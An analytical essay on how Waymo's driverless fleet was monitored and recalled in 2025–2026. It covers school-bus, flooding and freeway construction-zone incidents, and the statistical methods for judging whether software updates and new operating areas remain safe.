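NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026 that the hotfix could not have prevented. An empty Waymo car travelling in the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

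This failure lay in remote assistance, because the car behaved correctly until a person gave it incorrect guidance. The software may also have been partly at fault, since the car needed help even though the weather was clear and the bus had strobing red lights and two extended stop arms. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The event also shows how an operator could undercount such failures. If the software counts stopped school buses by each vehicle's final classification, the assistant's "No" would remove this bus from the count, and the log would show nothing unusual. An operator can guard against this by having a second person check a random sample of the assistants' answers against the video. In Austin, the bus's own cameras, which film vehicles passing its stop arms, provided an outside check.

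Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car. That lends some support to a comparison with ordinary drivers, but it does not excuse the Waymo car under the "competent and careful" benchmark in the UN rules.

### Did the school-bus remedy work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy for an earlier recall was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified during its evaluation took place after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the hotfix. The query covers 2,895 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report.

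Cars therefore kept passing school buses after the hotfix, but it may still have made a difference. The first known event came eight weeks before the rollout ended, and the query came almost a year after, a period with perhaps 36 school weeks, leaving out holidays. If the fleet had passed buses at a constant weekly rate throughout, 36 out of every 44 incidents, or 82%, would have come after the fix. If only 51% did, the weekly rate fell by about 77%. Saying that "most" incidents came after the fix is consistent with either case. If the fleet grew, the rate per car improved more than the weekly rate did, and public attention probably led more people to report incidents in the later period.

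The later incidents may also have several causes. The hotfix changed how the car weighed blocking a bus against staying still. A wrong answer from an assistant is a separate fault, and so is a failure to recognise the bus. NHTSA says it wants to identify the causes of the incidents after the remedy, which suggests it doesn't yet assume they match the original cause.

Waymo could probably have tested the hotfix within days. Suppose its cars had been illegally passing one in 500 stopped school buses. If they met 1,500 stopped buses after the hotfix without a violation, the company could be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. A fleet of 3,067 cars that each met one stopped school bus a week would have 1,500 encounters in half a week. The test would need a record of encounters that does not depend on the car's own classification, such as labels from an offline model, audited by humans.

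Reuters' report on the query includes no direct response from Waymo, but repeats the company's earlier statement that the update made cars slow down appropriately and remain stationary. In the recall report, Waymo pointed out that no collision had occurred and that the sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working while a car passed a bus. The point about the sensors is fair for a child in plain view, but not for one hidden by the bus.

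### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. A car can lose control in deep water.

The car again perceived the problem but responded to it wrongly. A monitor for unusual inputs would have added nothing, because the car had already detected that the lane might be impassable. A simple consistency check would have been more useful. It would save a clip whenever the car reports a possibly impassable lane and then enters it, and running it over older logs could show how often cars had done this without anyone noticing. The recall covers systems produced from March 2022 onwards, so a recent update apparently did not cause the behaviour, and a rollback would not have fixed it.

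Waymo does not explain in the filing how it learned of the event, but it acted on the same day. It used weather-based controls and map changes to bar its cars from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The Safety Board decided on a recall four days later.

Waymo could impose the restriction quickly because it did not need to diagnose the fault first. The restriction relies on the forecast and the map. A burst water main can flood a road on a dry day, and a car that reached the water would presumably still slow down and drive in. Waymo told NHTSA that it was developing a final remedy. On 11 May the regulator marked the recall "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report. At that point the restriction was the only protection, and the filing lists no later flood event that would show how well it works.

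### Closed freeway lanes

Construction zones were already a known hazard for Waymo. NHTSA had opened an earlier investigation after 22 reports of unexpected driving, and a letter it sent in May 2024 listed cars that had driven into construction zones.

The freeway events began in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, when one car drove past a ramp-closure sign and into a planned construction zone. On 19 April, five more did the same. The Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April to review these events and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them.

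On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Better information about planned closures would have helped the cars in Phoenix, which had missed signs at the ramps, but driving between cones is a different problem. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* quotes Waymo as saying it had restricted its cars voluntarily and notified state and federal regulators.

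Waymo filed the recall on 17 June. As amended on 2 July, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) attributes the behaviour to giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a planning fault, which requires different priorities in the software, and the second is a perception fault, which requires more labelled recordings of cones and signs. The "and/or" leaves open how many of the cars had each fault.

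The version that NHTSA received in June describes the remedy in a single vague sentence about software improvements and operational protocols. According to the more detailed July amendment, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and to let remote assistants do more for a car that has entered one. It installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

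The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the chronology in the new recall report, 26E086. Waymo's cars had at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November the company updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", which suggests it was trying to encounter fewer closures rather than handle them better. Three days later, three cars drove into freeway lanes closed off with cones. Rivers reports that a day after three cars had entered a construction zone, another Waymo briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

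On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways under both the company's commercial and testing permits, as *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports. The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo then paused all its US freeway operations, which had been running in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts this as the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year.

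Waymo told Reuters that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries and that its technology outperforms comparable human drivers. It called the two November recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology. On 30 November, Rivers reported that the company still had no final fix and that its cars remained off freeways.

The autumn events may have had a different cause from those in spring. The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's system, while the November recall also covered the sixth, which has different sensors. Without a breakdown of the events by generation and software version, nobody outside the company can tell whether the June remedy failed on the cars that received it or whether newer cars had a similar fault.

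### How long each step took

| Events | First known event | First restriction on record | Software fix on every affected car | Similar events afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | None in the recall report | After 8 weeks | Yes |
| Flooded road | 20 April 2026 | The same day | None by mid-May | None in the filing |
| Freeways, Phoenix | 11 April 2026 | After 9 days at the earliest | After 11 weeks | Yes, in May |
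| Freeways, Bay Area | 18 May 2026 | The next day | After 6 weeks | Yes, from October |
| Freeways, autumn | 1 October 2026 or soon after | 11 November, by order of the state | None by 30 November | Yes, three days after an update |

Waymo restricted its cars quickly when an event was plainly dangerous or when several occurred together. It did so within a few hours of a single flood event. In Phoenix, the committee began its review nine days after the first car entered a construction zone, but one day after the next five did. Finding the cause and changing the software took weeks, even though Waymo owned the fleet and had full logs.

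In the autumn the order was reversed. Waymo's first recorded step was a software update, up to five weeks after the first incident, and the state imposed the first recorded restriction. One possible reason is that the incidents were spread out. Seven cars in a single day will trigger almost any alarm, but eight incidents over 37 days may look like isolated errors to a team that reviews each one separately. A running total such as CUSUM is designed to detect this kind of slow accumulation. The company may also have trusted its June remedy and treated the first few incidents as residual cases. The published chronology doesn't favor either explanation.

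Lifting a restriction was the riskier decision. Waymo's cars returned to freeways on 25 June, and the known incidents resumed about 14 weeks later. An operator could widen freeway access in stages, as it would roll out a new release, starting with a few cars on stretches with known roadworks, with a person ready to intervene.

### Counting incursions without exposure

The filings and news reports describe at least 24 cars entering closed or active construction lanes on freeways in 2026: six in Phoenix, seven in the Bay Area in May, eight in October and early November, and three on 9 November. Fifteen of these entries happened on just three dates. The cars run much the same software, so when one misreads a closure, the next to arrive will probably misread it too. The 24 entries may therefore amount to only about a dozen independent events.

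The operator can also prevent repeat incursions by treating the first one as a report of a closure and blocking that stretch for the rest of the fleet within minutes. On those three dates, this would have prevented up to 12 of the 15 incursions, provided that the cars on each date met the same closure and did not all arrive at once. Waymo has not published the times or exact locations needed to check this.

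The most serious gap is exposure, the number of times the cars encountered the hazard. None of the published filings gives the number of freeway closures they encountered, and without it the incident counts can't show whether the June software worked. Suppose Waymo's cars encountered 2,000 closures in the spring and drove in 13 times, a rate of 0.65%. If they encountered 10,000 between late June and 9 November, the 11 known incursions give a rate of 0.11%, and the software prevented about five in six incursions. If they encountered only 1,700, the rate is still 0.65% and the software had no effect.

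Total mileage is a poor substitute for the number of encounters with a hazard. Two million miles a week include city streets, school holidays and nights without roadworks, so a fleet could halve its incidents per mile by driving more where the hazard never occurs. Regulators have begun to request encounter counts. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was running at the time of each incident. With both, an analyst could compare incidents per encounter before and after the hotfix.

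## Judging whether the model is still safe

Counting encounters can show whether an operator has fixed one fault. To judge whether the whole vehicle is still safe, the operator also needs evidence about deaths and serious injuries, which are so rare that a large fleet can go months without one.

### What a record without deaths proves

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If its true rate is r deaths per mile and the miles are independent, the chance of that clean record is:

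(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

The highest plausible rate is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, so with 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than 3/n, where n is the number of miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate in 2024, a fleet needs 250 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. NHTSA (2026) estimates a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which raises the requirement to 273 million miles. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 1.02, which raises it to 294 million. The full-year rate may be higher, as it was in 2025, when the first-half rate was 1.05. A single death during the test miles raises the 3 in the formula to 4.74, and the requirement at the 1.02 rate to 465 million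 miles.

No single software release comes close to driving enough miles to show that it is as safe as human drivers. If 4,000 vehicles each drive 150 miles a day on a release that lasts six weeks, they cover about 25 million miles. If no one dies in those miles, the upper bound on the release's death rate is 11.9 per 100 million miles, nearly 12 times the human rate. A release ten times as deadly as human drivers would still have about an 8% chance of finishing its six weeks with no deaths.

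An operator can get an answer sooner by counting serious injuries. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that kill or seriously injure someone, so 14 million miles without such a crash are enough to show that a fleet matches them. The fleet in the example drives that far in 24 days. The operator also wants to know whether the new release is as good as the last one. Waymo's own rate is about 0.011 per million miles. If a release tripled that rate, the expected number of serious crashes in six weeks would be 0.8, with a 43% chance of none, so the release could still beat the human benchmark.

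### Waymo's crash record

The largest comparison with human drivers is on Waymo's online safety hub. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and differences. The intervals are approximate and do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

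| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A death or serious injury | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |

The benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, weighted toward the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report to police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

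The estimates have also changed little as the miles accumulated. *Comparison of Waymo Rider Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025 and found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%. The figure is still 96% now that the data cover almost five times as many miles.

An outside study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to police was 68% lower. That reduction is smaller than Waymo's own figure, but it includes crashes in which nobody was hurt.

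The comparison has no separate figure for deaths because Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to judge them. It also has two gaps that more miles on the same streets will not fill. It covers only surface streets, and its human benchmark is the average driver, not the competent and careful driver in the UN rules. Careful drivers would have to crash less than a fifth as often as average drivers to match Waymo's injury record. That seems unlikely, but nobody has measured it in these cities. Scanlon and colleagues describe an earlier study by Goodall that estimated crash rates for sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers. Applying its method to Waymo's streets would show how much of Waymo's advantage remains against such drivers.

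### Whether old miles count for new software

The 271.3 million miles come from many software releases. Waymo pools them because splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part, and it points out that researchers who study automatic emergency braking often pool data from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the technology's average effect so far. Using the total as evidence that the current release is safe also requires assuming that updates since those miles were driven have not made the cars less safe.

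Operators have good reason to carry evidence forward from one update to the next. An update usually leaves most of the vehicle unchanged, and developers rerun old tests to look for new mistakes. An operator that discarded its record at every update would never have more than about 25 million miles of evidence.

Safety evidence gathered before retraining may not apply afterward, because retraining can introduce mistakes anywhere and regression tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them. A model that assumes steadily improving reliability can help predict the next version's reliability, but some updates reduce it, so each version still needs some road testing.

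Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) gives partial weight to old evidence. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate, and updates it with the miles driven. Nobody can justify all those probabilities, yet they largely determine the answer when there are few or no deaths. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask engineers for only a few beliefs, then search all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one that gives the least favourable result.

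In their main example, the human rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and engineers are 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% on a rate just above the human one, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to expose. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is:

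C = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Here θ is the engineers' initial confidence (0.9), ε is their target rate and p is the human rate. C reaches 95% after 69 million miles, compared with 275 million under the rule of three. If the engineers were only 10% confident at the start, reaching 95% would take 476 million miles. The required mileage therefore depends heavily on the prior belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety layer without machine learning could justify a strong prior belief, because engineers can verify it by conventional means. That justification is weaker for Waymo, whose checking layer also uses AI.

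To assess an update, the method also uses the engineers' confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. The table assumes the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. The last column assumes the fleet drives 600,000 miles a day, as in the earlier example.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | None |
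| 99% | 19 million | 32 days |
| 80% | 170 million | 283 days |

At 80% confidence, the operator needs more miles than the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch. Zhao and colleagues explain that the operator had a 90% belief that the old version met the engineering target, but has only the weaker belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. The old miles also can't rule out the most troublesome possibility, that the old version was nearly perfect and the update made it less safe. A longer clean record can even give that possibility more weight.

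With a six-week release cycle, the method is practical only if the engineers can be about 99% sure that each update doesn't make the car worse. A track record alone could hardly justify that confidence, because by the rule of three it takes about 300 updates with no bad ones to show that fewer than one in 100 is bad. At one update every six weeks, that would take about 35 years. Waymo's August 2025 release made its cars worse at waiting for school buses, although it may not have raised their overall crash rate.

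In CBI, the least favourable prior depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues show that using the prior for the average death rate to answer a question about an upper limit gives results that are too optimistic. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, a log that counts a safety monitor's failures without separating missed dangers from needless interventions can also produce dangerously optimistic claims, even when analysts try to use it cautiously.

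Some researchers accept that a release can't be proven safe in advance and concentrate on limiting the harm it could do. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) would allow deployment when expected safety is acceptable but uncertain, provided that the company can rely on field feedback to reduce the uncertainty aggressively. Bishop and colleagues call the gradual version of this "confidence bootstrapping". According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), they consider this process inevitable and use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to limit the risk at each stage. For example, a release ten times as deadly as human drivers would be expected to kill two to three people in six weeks on 4,000 vehicles, compared with 0.03 in a first stage of ten days on 200 vehicles.

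Waymo's public download gives miles by place but not by software version. If it gave both, outsiders could count how often an update was followed by more injury crashes, and confidence that an update is no worse than the version it replaced would no longer depend on the company's judgement alone.

### A good average and a recurring fault

The hub's totals give a rough injury-crash rate for the second quarter of 2026. Through March, Waymo reported 220.6 million miles, and its figures imply 156 injury crashes, or 0.71 per million miles. The June figures add 50.7 million miles and 27 crashes, or 0.53 per million. Chance could explain the lower rate, and Waymo may have reclassified some older crashes, but the crash record shows no decline in safety. In the same three months, one Waymo car drove into floodwater and 13 entered closed freeway lanes.

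These facts are compatible because Waymo's average crash rate could rise sharply and still be far below the human rate. Suppose a fault caused one extra serious crash every 100 million miles. Waymo's rate would almost double, from 1.1 to 2.1 per 100 million miles, compared with about 21 for human drivers in the same places. The published reduction would fall from 95% to 90%, and most readers would see no reason for concern. The freeway incursions could not affect the figure because the comparison excludes freeways.

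The average injury rate suggests that a trip in a Waymo on these streets is less likely to injure someone than the same trip with an ordinary driver. That is a good reason not to ground the whole fleet over a fault that a restriction can contain. It does not justify leaving the fault in place, because schoolchildren and road workers would face a risk that the company could remove. Waymo says that its safety case, not the hub, establishes whether its cars are "safe enough". A safety-case claim that the car stays stopped for school buses is false if the car drives on, however few people it injures elsewhere.

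Counts of encounters, like those NHTSA requested for school buses, would show whether such a fault was gone. Comparing them with counts for human drivers at the same bus stops and lane closures would show how much the fault mattered.

### New cities, snow and freeways

Miles already driven are weaker evidence of safety when the driving changes. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the distance Waymo had driven in Atlanta, and that Waymo had none. A fleet as dangerous as that driver would have had a 30% chance of the same result. By June the expected number had risen to 1.9 and Waymo still had none, which an equally dangerous fleet would have had a 15% chance of achieving. Waymo would need almost 14 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash to bring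 that chance down to 5%, and it had driven 8.6 million.

Injury crashes of any severity are more informative. Waymo had seven in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 56, so its advantage seems to have carried over to a new city. Atlanta has little snow, though, and its surface streets are much like those elsewhere.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies CBI to a change of season. In its numerical example, a car drives in the same city first in autumn and winter, then in spring and summer. Difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total, so the assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous. With 200 failure-free scenarios from the new season, adding 1,000 from the old one raises confidence that the car meets its target from 84% to 90%. About 120 more scenarios from the new season would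 have the same effect, and further old scenarios would add progressively less.

In that example, conditions became easier, but they become harder when a company expands from Phoenix to a snowy city. Few assessors would be confident that the vehicles are at least as safe in snow. If that confidence is only 10% and the other beliefs stay the same, the guaranteed confidence for the new setting in Zhao and colleagues' model is zero, however many miles the vehicles drove in the old one. Summer driving may still show that the brakes and computers are reliable, but evidence that the machine-learning model detects pedestrians in falling snow has to be collected in snow.

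The hub has no such evidence, because none of its cities gets appreciable snow, and Waymo says its freeway mileage is too limited for a comparison. Expanding within a city can also change the benchmark. Scanlon and colleagues report that the part of San Francisco where Waymo first tested had a lower crash rate than the county average, while the streets it drove after its commercial launch had a rate more than 30% above that average.

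They recommend that companies publish their benchmarks before the miles accumulate, because a company with plenty of data could otherwise wait for a favourable result and report only that one. For snow or freeways, the company would state the human crash rate in those conditions, the outcomes it will count and the mileage at which it will report. Miles broken down by weather and road type would then show whether its safety record also holds there.

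### Whether leading indicators predict crashes

Leading indicators such as late detections and hard braking are useful only if they increase before crashes do, and there is little evidence that this happens in driverless fleets. The European Commission's results were encouraging, but they came from human drivers.

Takeovers by safety drivers are the most widely reported indicator, but Zhao and colleagues argue that using them to measure safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. As the software improves, safety drivers see fewer failures and may trust it more, so they may be slower to notice the next failure. Takeovers could then fall faster than the danger. A company judged by its takeover count also has a reason to discourage takeovers. A falling trend doesn't show whether the latest update is safe, because the data come entirely from earlier versions.

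The operator could test directly whether late detections predict injury crashes. It would group its driving by week and district, rank the groups by their rate of late detections, and split them into two halves with equal mileage. It would then count the injury crashes that followed in each half, using a method that should be fixed in advance. If the half with the higher rate had twice the crash risk, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would split into about 122 and 61, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance.

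However, 88 of those crashes were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, and in many of them another driver may have run into the Waymo. Only 24 involved an injured pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, the people a perception model is most likely to miss. A split of 16 and 8 would be weak evidence, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. A reliable test needs about 70 such crashes, which would take nearly 800 million miles of driving. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total around the end of 2028. Several companies could reach it sooner by pooling their data, if they first agreed on what counts as a late detection.

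### Hazards that no monitor was built to see

Monitoring finds the problems that its designers anticipated, plus some that happen to set off the same alarms. Hodge and colleagues note that designers may not fully know a system's environment in advance, which makes unknown scenarios more likely. Even the crash comparison misses some problems. Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car made no contact, to match the way police reports count vehicles. The comparison would not count a collision between two other cars avoiding a Waymo that had stopped suddenly, or the death of a patient whose ambulance a Waymo had delayed.

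The operator can't list unknown hazards, but it can estimate how often they still turn up. A method from Good and Turing, first used in codebreaking and later to estimate how many species a survey has missed, needs only two counts:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total events

Suppose engineers investigate 200 safety events and sort them by cause, and 12 causes appear only once. The chance that the next event has a new cause is about 6%. If the figure is still 6% after another 200 events, the fleet is encountering new hazards as fast as before, and any claim in the safety case that the hazard list is nearly complete is wrong. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide the causes, and it covers only events that somebody noticed.

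It also matters who first notices a new hazard. A company could publish a yearly list of newly discovered hazards and state whether it learned of each one through its own monitoring, a remote assistant, a complaint, the police or a journalist. If outsiders found half of them, the company's monitoring would be missing many hazards.

### Who checks the operator's figures

Outsiders can check a company's crash counts much more easily than the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, and NHTSA can investigate if the reports look wrong, but the rules do not require companies to report mileage. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work at Waymo, know of no other company that publishes its mileage in a form researchers can use. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, so even the independent study depended on the company for its mileage.

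This dependence on Waymo's reported mileage does not seriously weaken the overall injury record. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, the reduction would be 80% instead of 82%. The reduction would disappear only if the company had claimed more than five times its true mileage, which a check of odometer readings would quickly reveal.

Outsiders have much less data on the measures that could show a model getting worse before anyone is hurt. They cannot see late detections, near misses, the clips that labellers excluded or the software version running each time. Scanlon and colleagues call for peer review, data access for independent researchers and joint studies, but their proposals mainly concern crashes and mileage.

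The missing check is an outside audit of the model itself. An independent body would have its own labellers check a random sample of the driving, then publish its estimate of the model's miss rate beside the company's. An audit of the size described earlier would take one person about half a year, so cost is a much smaller obstacle than getting access to the recordings, partly because of the privacy of the people in them.
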